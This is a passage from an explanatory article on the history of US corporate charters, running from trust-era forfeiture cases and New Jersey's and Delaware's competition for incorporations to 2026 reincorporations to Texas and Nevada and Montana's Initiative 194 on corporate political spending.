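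| Who objects to an act outside the purpose clause | English law after *Ashbury* | Model Business Corporation Act | UK Companies Act 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, to escape a contract | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed if the other party acted in good faith |
| The other party, to escape a contract | Probably allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A shareholder | Could ask a court to stop the act | Can ask a court to stop it, if that is fair to those affected | Can ask a court to stop it, unless the company is already legally bound |
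| The company, against its own directors | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The attorney general | Little role with registered companies | Can seek to dissolve a company that keeps exceeding its powers | No special role |

These reforms reduced the risk that purpose clauses posed to outsiders and made directors bear the cost of a breach. As a result, a purpose clause now restrains a company mainly when its shareholders want it to.

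### Taking the charter away

A company could forfeit its charter without breaking a contract. The New York Superior Court's *Lorillard v. Clyde* (1891) quoted an older opinion by Justice Story, who held that every grant carried a tacit condition that the charter could be lost for misuse. In *People v. Buffalo Stone Cement Co* (1892), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, accepted that a company could forfeit its charter by neglecting its duties, even if it had no bad motive. In practice, states rarely went as far as forfeiture, and the best-known attempts were against the trusts of the 1880s.

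In a trust of this kind, the shareholders of several companies transferred their shares to trustees in exchange for trust certificates. The trustees voted the shares and pooled the profits. Each company kept its own charter and appeared independent, so the trust avoided the rules against one corporation owning or merging with another.

### The sugar trust

The North River Sugar Refining Company of New York was one of about twenty refiners that joined the sugar trust in 1887. Its stockholders voted unanimously in April to take part. They claimed to have withdrawn in November, but three weeks later they sold all their shares for $325,000 to John Searles, the treasurer of another refinery in the combination. Searles passed the shares to the trust's eleven-member board. The refinery then stopped refining sugar.

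The state sued to dissolve the company and won at trial in January 1889. A report from New York in Papers Past's *American Trade Trusts* said the press agreed that the ruling was a death blow to the trusts. The company appealed, arguing that its stockholders had joined the trust as individuals and that the corporation itself had done nothing.

Judge Francis Finch of the New York Court of Appeals rejected this in *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.* (1890). He wrote that the state had granted the charter to living people, and that when all of them acted together to change how the company worked, the state could treat their conduct as the company's. The company had surrendered its independence to an outside board and helped form a partnership of corporations, which the law prohibited. The court upheld the dissolution.

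Finch also made forfeiture hard to obtain. The state had to prove a material breach that harmed or threatened the public, because dissolution was a sentence of "corporate death". The court declined to decide whether the trust was an unlawful monopoly, and held against the company because it had combined in the wrong legal form. The court conceded that one very rich person could legally have bought all the refineries, and a New York statute already allowed manufacturers to merge. New York courts still apply a demanding test. In 2022 a judge refused to let the state's attorney general seek the dissolution of the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, but let her other claims of serious financial misconduct continue.

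The company penalised in 1890 no longer made anything, and its former owners had already taken their money. In January 1891 the trust reorganised as the American Sugar Refining Company, a corporation chartered in New Jersey, whose laws allowed one company to hold shares in others. It bought four Philadelphia competitors in 1892 and then controlled about 98% of American sugar refining. The federal government sued to undo the purchases, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1895 because it considered manufacturing a matter for the states. The press had been right that the trust was finished as a legal form, but the combination was now larger than it had been before the 1890 penalty.

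### Standard Oil in Ohio

Standard Oil had invented the form. Under an 1882 agreement, the owners of 34,993 of the 35,000 shares in the Standard Oil Company of Ohio transferred them to nine trustees based in New York. The agreement stayed secret until 1888, when New York Senate investigators obtained a copy. The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter from the 1904 history by Ida Tarbell, a journalist and fierce critic of the company, describes how the agreement led to a lawsuit in Ohio. In 1889 David Watson, the state's attorney general, bought a fifty-cent book about trusts and found the agreement printed at the end, and he sued in May 1890.

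Watson came under pressure to drop the suit. Marcus Hanna, a powerful Ohio Republican and a friend of John D. Rockefeller, wrote to him to object. A newspaper published a version of Hanna's letter in 1897 based on people's memories, but its reporter also found Watson's reply in the official files, which confirms that Hanna had complained. A different attorney general might well have dropped the case, and nobody else in Ohio was trying to enforce the charter.

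In *State v. Standard Oil Co* (1892), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled against the company on nearly every point. Like the New York court, the judges refused to separate the corporation from the stockholders who controlled it. They held that the company had no power to place itself under the trustees' control, and that the trust's aim was a virtual monopoly. The trust might have made oil cheaper, as its defenders claimed, but the judges thought the law should consider the usual effects of monopolies.

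Even so, the company kept its charter, because Ohio law barred a forfeiture suit brought more than five years after the offence. The state said it had not known about the agreement until 1889, but the court found no exception for ignorance. The trust's secrecy had therefore protected the company from the heaviest penalty. A separate rule gave the state twenty years to challenge the continuing use of a power the company did not have. Under that rule, the court barred the company from carrying out the agreement, paying dividends to the trustees or letting them vote its shares.

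The company asked for time, and the chief justice said informally that the court would not interfere during an honest effort to comply. The certificate holders voted to end the trust on 21 March 1892. Each holder was to exchange his certificates for a proportionate share in each of twenty companies, and the trust's lawyer assured them that their interests would not change. Rockefeller and the other trustees exchanged theirs by November. But 477,881 of the 972,500 certificates were still outstanding a year after the vote, and Tarbell reports the same number after two, three and four years. The trustees kept collecting dividends and passing them to the holders.

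In 1897 Frank Monnett, by then Ohio's attorney general, began contempt proceedings, which ended without a penalty. The federal government later called the dissolution a sham. Its complaint, as summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1911), alleged that the trustees had moved the shares of 64 companies into the 20 they still controlled. In January 1899 the owners changed the charter of Standard Oil of New Jersey to let it do "all kinds of mining, manufacturing, and trading business", lay pipelines and hold other companies' shares. They raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and made it the owner of the whole group.

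A federal court ordered the group's breakup in 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1911. The judges relied on the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law of 1890, which applied to the New Jersey company whatever its charter allowed. Shareholders received stock in each of the 33 companies that left the group, much as the 1892 plan had proposed, so at first the same people owned them all. But unlike Ohio's court, which could control only the Ohio company, the federal court had authority over all the companies and could forbid them to recombine.

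Illinois had a little more success against the whiskey trust, which had turned itself into an Illinois corporation in 1890 and bought its members' distilleries outright. In *Distilling & Cattle Feeding Co. v. People ex rel. Moloney* (1895), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a judgment removing the company's right to operate. By then the business was insolvent, and a new company organised by its investors took over the distilleries.

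### Companies chartered in other states

A state could in theory have stopped these escapes by refusing to admit companies with looser charters. The law on admission began with a dispute over bills of exchange that the Bank of Augusta, a Georgia corporation, had bought in Alabama. Joseph Earle, a merchant, refused to pay them, arguing that a Georgia bank had no power to make contracts in Alabama. A federal judge agreed, which alarmed merchants across the country. The former Second Bank of the United States, by then operating under a Pennsylvania charter, had lost a similar case.

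In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839) the Supreme Court reversed the decision. Taney wrote that a corporation "must dwell in the place of its creation" but could send agents to make contracts in other states. Those states were presumed to consent as a matter of courtesy, which lawyers call comity, unless they made a contrary policy clear. Alabama had not, so the banks could collect.

Virginia tested that right in 1866 with a law that required insurers from other states to deposit bonds with its treasurer before they could get a licence. Samuel Paul, an agent for several New York insurers, sold a policy without a licence, and a court fined him $50. He appealed to the Constitution's privileges clause, which entitles the citizens of each state to the privileges of citizens in the others. The Supreme Court upheld the fine in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), holding that a corporation was not a citizen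 for this purpose and that selling insurance was not interstate commerce. A state could therefore exclude a corporation from another state or admit it on any terms it chose. Atkinson (2021), in *American Frankenstein*, points out that such corporate lawsuits led judges to read the privileges clause narrowly for individuals as well.

In *Harding v. American Glucose Co.* (1899), the Illinois Supreme Court held that foreign corporations had no greater powers in Illinois than local ones, and that a court could stop one from transferring its Illinois land to another as part of an illegal combination. A minority shareholder brought the suit, so enforcement in this case did not depend on an attorney general.

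Texas went furthest against Standard Oil. It cancelled the permit of the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, a Missouri corporation in the Standard group, for breaking its antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in 1900. The company dissolved, took out a new Missouri charter under the same name, and got a new permit after its president swore that Standard had no interest in it. Texas later learned that Standard still owned most of the shares, sued again, and won a penalty of over $1.6 million. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty in 1909, and the company had to leave the state. The fine hurt the company much more than losing the first permit, because a new charter could not cancel a debt. Even then, a firm linked to the same president bought the company's Texas property.

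The Supreme Court meanwhile narrowed what a state could demand of companies from other states. In 1878 it held that Florida could not keep out Western Union, because Congress had authorised telegraph lines along the country's main routes. In 1910 it struck down a $20,100 Kansas fee based on Western Union's entire capital, most of which the company used outside the state. In 1922 it held that Arkansas could not revoke an out-of-state company's licence for using the federal courts. In 1944 it decided that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce after all, although Congress soon returned most insurance regulation to the states.

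By 1985 little remained of the rule that a state could set any terms it liked. Alabama taxed insurers from other states at a higher rate than its own, and the Court held in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* that favouring local companies was not a legitimate reason for the higher rate. A state can still require foreign corporations to register and can subject them to the same taxes, safety rules and antitrust laws as local firms. It usually cannot exclude a company engaged in interstate commerce merely because another state gave it a broader charter. Montana's litigation has reopened the question of whether a state can instead limit the powers of every corporation operating within its borders, local or foreign.

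## Competition between chartering states

The sugar and oil combinations both moved under New Jersey corporations after courts in their home states ruled against them. New Jersey had been attracting a few outside companies since 1875, when it passed a general incorporation law looser than its neighbours'. In 1888 its legislators set out to attract more and collect the fees. As Lamoreaux (2023) explains in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*, they did so by relaxing two common-law rules that had made it hard for corporations to combine. One barred a corporation from buying another's shares unless a statute or its charter expressly allowed it, and the other required every shareholder to approve a merger.

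At first New Jersey let only certain companies hold shares in others. An act of 1893 made the power unconditional, according to the Supreme Court opinion *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933). Pennsylvania had earlier created a few holding companies by special act, which caused a scandal that helped persuade the state to ban special charters. New Jersey was the first state to offer the power to hold shares in other companies to anyone who registered.

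### How a holding company avoided the limits

Suppose three New York glassmakers want to combine in 1889, and each already has $5 million of capital, the most New York then allowed. They cannot form one company with $15 million. One of them also cannot buy the other two, because New York generally prohibited corporations from owning other corporations' shares.

Their promoters register a new company in New Jersey with $15 million of authorised capital and a purpose clause that lets it hold shares. The new company offers the glassmakers' shareholders its own shares in exchange for theirs. Once it has a majority of the votes in each glassmaker, it elects all three boards, which can then agree on prices or close a factory. The three New York companies still make only glass, and none has exceeded its capital cap. If the New Jersey company later buys a coal mine, the glassmakers' purpose clauses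 do not apply, because no glassmaker owns the mine.

The promoters also need less money than they would for a full merger. The New Jersey company can control the glassmakers with just over half the voting shares in each, or a little more than $7.5 million in all. A second holding company could control the New Jersey company with just over half of that company's shares. If every company has only voting shares, each extra layer roughly halves the investment needed to control the same $15 million.

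Courts had ruled against the trusts for putting corporations under outside trustees, but a holding company's charter expressly allowed it to own shares in other corporations, and it voted them like any other shareholder. New York could still prosecute the glassmakers for restraining trade, but it could no longer win just by showing that they had combined in an unauthorised form, which had been the easiest thing to prove.

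### What New Jersey earned

By the 1890s New Jersey charged companies 20 cents for every $1,000 of authorised capital when they registered. It then charged an annual franchise tax of 0.1% on the first $3 million of issued stock, 0.05% on the next $2 million and $50 for each million above that. The glassmakers' holding company would pay $3,000 to register and $4,500 a year. A company that issued $110 million of stock, the amount Standard Oil of New Jersey authorised in 1899, would pay $9,250 a year. The tax took a much smaller share of a very large company's capital, so a combination had little reason to stay small.

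By Brandeis's figures, promoters formed 1,336 New Jersey corporations with over $2 billion of authorised capital in the first seven months of 1899. The seven largest trusts in 1904 all had New Jersey charters. In 1905 the state had a surplus of almost $3 million, and Governor Franklin Murphy announced that none of its income came directly from the people.

Charter fees account for only part of that surplus. New Jersey had long relied on taxes from its largest railroad, the historian Max Jerneck told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine. He thinks politicians learned from this that they could give up control of corporations and tax them instead. Once the money was paying for public services, they were reluctant to make the law stricter.

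### Delaware copies the law

Delaware had no practical general incorporation law before its 1897 constitution banned special charters. In 1899 its legislators passed one largely copied from New Jersey's. They charged about three quarters as much as New Jersey to register a company and half as much in annual tax. That year the *American Law Review* mocked Delaware for wanting a share of the incorporation business before it was too late.

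Delaware had copied New Jersey's corporation law and charged companies less, but for more than a decade it did not displace New Jersey as the leading chartering state. Then in February 1913 New Jersey passed seven antitrust acts, the "Seven Sisters", at the urging of Governor Woodrow Wilson, the President-elect. They made it a crime to combine in restraint of trade, exposed directors to punishment, restricted mergers and, with a few exceptions, barred companies from buying shares in other corporations. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) gives the traditional account, in which these acts led many companies to move to Delaware. The chemicals maker Du Pont replaced its New Jersey company with a Delaware one in 1915, and General Motors did the same in 1916.

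New Jersey repealed most of the acts in 1917 and the rest by 1920, but it did not recover its lead. By the early 1930s about a third of the industrial companies on the New York Stock Exchange had Delaware charters. Founders probably cared not only about the current law but also about whether the legislature might change it again. Otherwise, the repeal should have brought many of them back.

The Seven Sisters acts of 1913 may not fully explain Delaware's success. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy, 1989) attributes it to changes in New Jersey's economy. As its industry grew, New Jersey had other sources of revenue and more voters with reasons to dislike the trusts, so it had less to lose by offending them. On this view, the acts were partly a result of the state's declining interest in the charter business. Several large companies also kept their New Jersey charters,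 including U.S. Steel until the 1960s and Standard Oil of New Jersey (later ExxonMobil) until 2026.

### Brandeis's account

Brandeis's history of these laws comes from his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*. In 1931 Florida required shops to pay an annual licence fee that rose with the number of stores their owner had. Thirteen corporations sued, and the Supreme Court struck down part of the law in 1933. Brandeis would have upheld it against the corporations. He argued that because a state could refuse to let anyone do local business in corporate form, it could also charge large corporations more for the privilege. To show why Florida might want to, he described how the states had lost their earlier controls on corporate size.

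| State | Last capital ceiling that Brandeis records | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| New York | $5 million | 1890 |
| Massachusetts | $1 million for manufacturers | 1899 |
| Pennsylvania | $5 million for iron and steel companies | 1905 |
| Vermont | $1 million | 1911 |
| Maryland | $3 million for mining companies | 1918 |
| New Hampshire | General ceiling | 1919 |
| Michigan | General ceiling | 1921 |
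| Indiana | $2 million for oil and gas companies | 1921 |
| Missouri | General ceiling | 1927 |
| Texas | Ceiling for certain companies | Still in force in 1933 |

Brandeis called the competition between states to charter companies a race "not of diligence but of laxity". He thought the leading industrial states had concluded that limits on corporations were futile rather than bad policy, because any company that disliked them could incorporate elsewhere, and the state would lose both the fees and the control.

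His evidence is strongest for New York. The state removed its capital ceiling and allowed some shareholding between companies in 1890, after firms had begun leaving for New Jersey. In 1892 the governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey law, saying that the company would otherwise go to New Jersey. The legislature loosened the general law again later that year and in 1901. Massachusetts revised its law in 1903 for a similar reason. The drafters wrote that companies had been using other states' laws "to the detriment of this Commonwealth".

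Some other states dropped their capital ceilings too early for competition with New Jersey after 1888 to be the cause. Ohio removed its ceiling in 1852 and Illinois in 1872. Many states had no ceiling to remove. Brandeis wrote that ceilings were "long universal", but Hilt found that most general manufacturing laws in 1860 had none. Lamoreaux's survey of seven industrial states shows that New Jersey and California set no maximum in their first general laws for manufacturers. New York's 1848 act had none, although an 1875 act set one of $2 million.

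The slow pace of the later repeals also undermines Brandeis's claim that competition forced states to remove their limits. Missouri kept its ceiling for 39 years after New Jersey began the competition. By 1903, fifteen years after New Jersey's law, only 13 other states had made mergers easier and only six let corporations hold one another's shares. Twenty-two states still limited how long a corporation could last, 21 regulated its borrowing and seven capped its capital. Most legislatures clearly felt no urgent need to match New Jersey. A limit could remain in force while the companies it was aimed at incorporated elsewhere, which would support Brandeis's other claim, that limits had become futile.

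Lamoreaux also questions whether states lost much money. States found they could tax foreign corporations for doing business locally, and 33 did so by 1915. Her best example is Illinois, where the secretary of state collected about $21,000 in fees of all kinds in 1887 and 1888. In 1905 and 1906 he collected about $613,000 from Illinois corporations and another $90,000 from foreign ones. Of the 581 foreign companies that paid, only 92 came from New Jersey. Many of the rest would never have incorporated in Illinois, so the state was taxing companies that had previously paid it nothing.

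Many states also required corporations chartered elsewhere to obey the limits on local ones. This rule was effective against an outside company that opened a factory or a shop. It was much harder to apply to a holding company whose only connection with the state was a block of shares in a local corporation. States could recover lost revenue more easily than lost control over corporations, and Brandeis cared most about control.

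### Scale, mergers and antitrust law

Economies of scale offer a simpler explanation for why states lifted capital caps. Steelworks and refineries needed far more capital in 1890 than textile mills had in 1811, and legislators had been raising the caps for decades to match such needs. Brandeis himself thought the old limits followed lawmakers' estimates of what an efficient business needed. Pennsylvania's higher cap for iron and steel fits this explanation well. Britain also set no general cap on capital in 1862, even though a single Parliament controlled company law there and faced no competing jurisdiction like New Jersey.

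Scale is a weaker explanation for holding companies. Many of them bought existing plants and closed some, as the sugar trust did. Closing old plants can lower costs, but it can also reduce competition. Factory size also doesn't explain why states dropped duration limits. Many general laws already let shareholders renew a charter by vote, which left those limits with little effect.

The timing of the great merger wave suggests that New Jersey's law made large combinations possible but did not cause them. More than 1,800 American firms disappeared into combinations between 1895 and 1904, most after 1897, almost a decade after the 1888 acts. The depression of 1893 had caused price wars among manufacturers with expensive plants to pay for, and when the stock market recovered, promoters could sell shares in a combination to the public. Most other states changed their laws after the wave, so many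 were accommodating large companies that already existed.

Antitrust law also encouraged mergers. The Sherman Act of 1890 threatened agreements between competitors, but in 1895 the Supreme Court refused to undo the sugar company's purchases. Manufacturers could reasonably conclude that a merger was safer than a cartel. Canada had looser rules on price-fixing, so its manufacturers had less need to merge, and its merger movement came later. By then Canadian federal law already suited large combinations, and the provinces had little reason to compete for charters.

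New Jersey charters stopped protecting companies from federal law in 1904, when the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Northern Securities, a $400 million New Jersey holding company that controlled two competing railroads. Some states relaxed their corporation laws but added antitrust conditions. New York's 1892 law barred corporations from combining to create a monopoly, and Ohio's 1902 law allowed a company to hold shares only in businesses that were "kindred but not competing".

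These conditions applied to what a company did rather than to its size or form, and proving a breach could take years. William Randolph Hearst, the newspaper owner, complained in 1900 that the American Ice Company had monopolised New York City's ice. The attorney general had to get a court's permission to question witnesses, and the company appealed as far as the U.S. Supreme Court. The company did not leave the state until 1911. A cap on capital would have been a cruder control, but officials could have checked compliance from a filed document.

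Competition therefore explains well why holding-company powers spread in New York and Massachusetts, but it explains rather poorly why capital caps disappeared across the country. Lamoreaux prefers the legal scholar Harwell Wells's account, in which most states were modernising their statutes for larger firms. But many of those firms had grown under New Jersey charters, and Wells's account has to allow for that.

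### A race to the bottom or the top

In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, revived Brandeis's argument in a new form. Managers usually decide where a company incorporates, and Delaware depends on incorporation fees. Cary concluded that Delaware had an incentive to write law that favoured managers at shareholders' expense, and that its rivals had to match it, a process scholars call a race to the bottom.

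Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law. Its managers would find it harder to raise money, and a buyer might take the company over and replace them. Managers would therefore look for a state whose law investors trusted, and states would race to the top. The argument holds only if investors notice differences between states' laws and managers suffer when share prices fall. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard later argued that it works for many routine rules but fails for those from which managers or controlling shareholders have the most to gain, such as rules on takeovers and conflicts of interest.

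Economists first tested these claims by watching share prices when companies announced a move. Roberta Romano of Yale reported in 1985 that prices rose on average, and most of the moves she studied were to Delaware. This counts against the simplest version of Cary's theory. But a company often moves because it is planning acquisitions or other changes, and investors may have been reacting to those plans.

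Robert Daines avoided that problem in 2001 by comparing companies that were already in Delaware with similar ones elsewhere. He used Tobin's *q*, which is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, and found that Delaware companies were worth about 5% more between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian repeated the comparison in 2004 with later years and found that the difference had existed only among smaller firms and had vanished after 1996. Better companies may have chosen Delaware, in which case its law did not create the extra value.

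Nevada, at the other extreme, markets itself to managers. In 2014 Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely than others to have to correct their published accounts. The state's lax law may have encouraged managers to be careless, or it may have attracted managers who already were. Either way, some companies chose Nevada for reasons that Winter's theory does not predict.

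States may also compete less for companies than either side assumes. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that most states earn almost nothing from incorporations and make little effort to attract them. Romano had already pointed out that the fees matter only to a small state. Bebchuk and others add that most companies choose between Delaware and the state where they have their headquarters, so Delaware has rarely faced a national rival.

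The studies of share prices and company values measure how charter competition affects shareholders. Nineteenth-century limits on capital and purpose mainly protected other people, including customers and smaller competitors. A monopoly could raise the value of its shares by raising its prices, and an economist using Tobin's *q* would count that as a success for the law. So even convincing evidence for the race to the top would not answer Brandeis's complaint about concentrated power.

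### Delaware's response to Tesla

In early 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court without juries, struck down a $56 billion pay package for Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that June. Delaware's Supreme Court later reversed the pay ruling, but by then other companies had begun to leave or threaten to. Directors also disliked a 2024 decision involving the dating company Match Group. The decision widened the range of deals with controlling shareholders that judges would examine for fairness, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026).

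Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. The Delaware law firm Potter Anderson says supporters stressed the need to protect the state's position and its franchise revenue. The act shields many deals between a company and its controlling shareholder from lawsuits if either an informed committee of independent directors or a vote of the other shareholders has approved them. Deals that take a company private need both approvals to be protected. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes can no longer count as controlling, so Musk, who had 22% of Tesla's votes when it left Delaware, would not have qualified. The act also restricts which company records shareholders can demand, and they often need these records before they can sue. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act against a shareholder's challenge on 27 February 2026, according to Skadden's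 *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

Texas opened a business court in September 2024. In 2025 it wrote into law the rule that courts should generally defer to directors' business decisions, and let public companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before suing on the company's behalf. At ExxonMobil, worth about $565 billion when it moved to Texas, a 3% threshold would be about $17 billion of shares. Nevada has extended its already broad protection of directors and officers from personal liability, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is “DExit” real?* (2026).

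### Who has left

Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* tracks public companies worth at least $250 million. Between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, 33 of them left Delaware and five moved in. The departures were less than 1% of the 3,579 listed American companies of that size, but they accelerated after SB 21. Twelve companies left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada, compared with 21 in the previous two years. Because Texas loosened its law within three months of SB 21, the figures cannot show how many would have left if Delaware had done nothing.

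Most companies going public still choose Delaware. Its share of stock market flotations by companies of this size fell from over 80% in 2022–2024 to 77% in 2025, then rose to 87% in the first half of 2026. Measured by market value, though, its share in those six months was only 7%, because SpaceX went public as a Texas corporation at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

ExxonMobil moved its charter from New Jersey to Texas on 1 July 2026, after 144 years as a New Jersey corporation. About 71% of the votes were in favour. Walter (2026), in *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas*, notes that the two main firms advising shareholders on how to vote opposed the move because it would make lawsuits harder. The company had been headquartered in Texas since 1989, so unlike the combinations of the 1890s, it moved its charter to a state where it already operated.

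Shareholders do not always approve a move to another state. Morrison (2026) reports in *Shareholder Approval Is Not Guaranteed for Texas and Nevada Reincorporations* that at five large, widely held companies that proposed moving to Texas or Nevada in 2026, support averaged 53% of all shares and two proposals failed. Founders with large blocks of shares can win approval more easily, as at Dell Technologies, where Michael Dell had 78% of the votes when the company left for Texas. Among companies that proposed moves in the second half of 2025, 81% cited the legal environment and 50% cited Delaware's taxes and fees, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026).

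Some fund managers also back such moves. *Reincorporations* (2026) reports that BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, supported 11 of the 12 proposals to move to Texas that public companies put to a vote between April and June 2026. This could mean that professional investors see little harm in Texas law, which would support Winter. But BlackRock also owns part of the new Texas Stock Exchange, so its votes may also reflect that interest.

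### Money and commitment

Delaware had more than 2.28 million registered entities at the end of 2025, including over two thirds of the Fortune 500, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. Founders created 334,461 of them that year, over 15% more than in 2024. Delaware's secretary of state partly credited SB 21 with calming companies, Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported. But large corporations pay most of the franchise tax, and most new entities are small. State forecasters expect no growth in revenue from the tax in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn’t released tax revenue data* (2026).

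Taxes and fees from registered businesses supplied 26.6% of Delaware's net revenue in the year to June 2026. Justin Fox's Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) recalls Romano's argument that this dependence attracts companies, because a state that needs their money is unlikely to turn against them. Texas is so large that such fees hardly matter to its budget.

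In November 2026, Texas voters replaced the three Republican-appointed judges on the court that hears business appeals with Democrats, and elected a Democratic governor who will choose the business court's judges in 2028. The new attorney general has promised to scrutinise Musk's business dealings. Texas corporate law has not changed, and Republicans still control the state senate. But companies that moved to Texas for a friendly legal climate now face the risk that elected officials will make the law less favourable to them, as New Jersey's did in 1913.

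Delaware cannot promise complete stability either, because its judges are independent of the legislators who want the revenue. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a plan by the internet company Cloudflare to preserve its founders' voting control. On 4 November the trading firm Virtu Financial, which was fighting a lawsuit before the same judge, announced a move to Texas. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *Delaware’s federal court forced litigation funders into the open*, predict that more companies will follow and accuse some Delaware judges of defying the legislature. A Cloudflare shareholder, however, might reasonably see the ruling as a reason to prefer Delaware.

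The competition in 2025 and 2026 has been over lawsuits, directors' liability and founders' control. No state needed to offer looser purpose clauses or higher capital caps, because Delaware, Texas and Nevada had all dropped such general limits long before.

### Federal charters

If companies escape limits by moving between states, Congress could in principle stop them by granting the charters itself. James Garfield, the first head of the federal Bureau of Corporations, recommended a federal licence or charter for interstate companies in 1904, and President Theodore Roosevelt supported federal control of this kind. In 1910 President William Howard Taft asked Congress for a federal incorporation law. Companies chartered under it would have lost the freedom, introduced by New Jersey, to hold shares in other corporations without official approval.

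But Taft's federal charter was to be voluntary, so a company that wanted to be a holding company could have kept its New Jersey charter. The federal government would have joined the competition between states without ending it. The obvious reason for a company to choose a federal charter was protection from state laws. Many progressives therefore saw the plan as a shelter for the trusts, while Southern Democrats opposed it as an attack on the states' powers. Hamill finds that by then the states' control of incorporation was too entrenched to reverse. In 1914 Congress instead passed the Clayton Act, which restricted anticompetitive purchases of shares, and created the Federal Trade Commission. Both applied to companies regardless of which state had chartered them.

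Later attempts also failed. Senators William Borah and Joseph O'Mahoney proposed compulsory federal licences for large companies in the late 1930s, but Congress had already chosen to regulate the sale of securities and require disclosure. In the 1970s, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called for federal charters for the largest corporations. Cary thought this politically unrealistic and proposed minimum federal standards for state-chartered companies. Each time, Congress could deal with a particular abuse without taking over all of corporate law, and so avoid a fight with the states that earned money from chartering companies.

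Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018 would have required companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain federal charters. A company could not have avoided the charter's duties by moving its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. Employees would have elected at least 40% of the directors, and directors would have had to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Companies would have needed approval from three quarters of their directors and three quarters of their shareholders for political spending. If a company repeatedly and seriously broke the law, a state attorney general could have asked a federal office to revoke its charter.

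Business groups objected that directors who answer to everyone can excuse almost any decision. Warren's supporters replied that worker directors would give employees votes as well as promises. The bill had no Republican support in a Republican-controlled Senate and never came to a vote. Warren wanted to change who controlled large corporations, but her bill did not limit their capital, their duration or the lawful businesses they could enter.

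## Montana's 2026 vote on corporate powers

On 3 November 2026 Montana voters approved Initiative 194, which removes the power of corporations and similar organisations operating in the state to spend money to influence elections. It does not limit a company's size, lifespan or lines of business. Unlike a federal chartering law, the measure needed only a majority of voters in one state. Its supporters wanted to get around a Supreme Court ruling that protects corporate political spending, so they revived the idea behind the old charters that a corporation has only the powers a state gives it.

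### What the measure changes

Montana law gives a corporation the powers that are "necessary or convenient" for its lawful purposes. The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* keeps that grant but provides that political spending can never count as necessary or convenient. Political spending means giving money or anything else of value to support or oppose a candidate, a party, a political committee or a ballot question. The measure also voids any clause in a company's articles that grants this power.

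The rule covers what the measure calls "artificial persons", including business corporations, nonprofits, partnerships, trade associations and many trusts. It exempts individuals, government bodies and political committees, which are groups organised to raise and spend money on elections. For example, the owner of a chain of hardware shops could give her own money to a candidate, but the chain could not. News organisations can still publish news and editorials unless a party, candidate or political committee controls them.

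Corporations chartered outside Montana face the same rule if they do business or hold property in the state. A company with no other connection to Montana counts as doing business there if it pays for or directs political spending in the state, even indirectly. A company therefore would not avoid the ban by moving its charter to Delaware. However, since *Bank of Augusta v. Earle*, the Supreme Court has narrowed the terms a state can set for out-of-state companies.

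### The penalties

If a Montana building company with ten shareholders bought $20,000 of television advertisements against a ballot measure and paid half in advance, the purchase would be void from the beginning, and the shareholders could not make it valid by approving it later. The station probably could not collect the other $10,000. The contractor Riche was in the same position after the *Ashbury* ruling.

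The building company also forfeits its "charter privileges", which include limited liability and perpetual duration. If one of its trucks then injured someone, the ten shareholders, including any who had opposed the advertisements, might have to pay from their own savings. To regain its privileges, the company would have to give up the money it had spent, certify that it would comply in future, and meet any further conditions the state set. The text does not specify who would receive the money, or whether shareholders would become liable for the company's existing debts.

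The penalty is much weaker for a corporation chartered outside Montana. It can lose only privileges conferred by Montana law, and a Delaware company gets its limited liability from Delaware. According to the ballot summary, violators would forfeit "all privileges to do business in Montana", but the forfeiture section does not mention the right to do business. The state could still ask a court to stop a Delaware company's spending and make the company give up the money. Even so, a company that expected to test the rule would have a reason to incorporate outside Montana.

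The attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcement, as in the old *quo warranto* cases. But forfeiture happens "as a matter of law", so an unpaid creditor might argue in an ordinary lawsuit that the shareholders had lost their protection. If courts accepted this, people with money at stake would have a reason to look for breaches. The measure takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it.

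### Withholding a power or restricting a right

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on corporations spending their own money on election advertising independently of candidates. The majority held that the First Amendment protects political speech even when the speaker is a corporation. The ruling left in place a separate ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates.

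Montana voters banned corporate election spending by initiative in 1912, after mining magnates had bribed legislators for years. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2012 by a 5–4 vote, relying on *Citizens United*.

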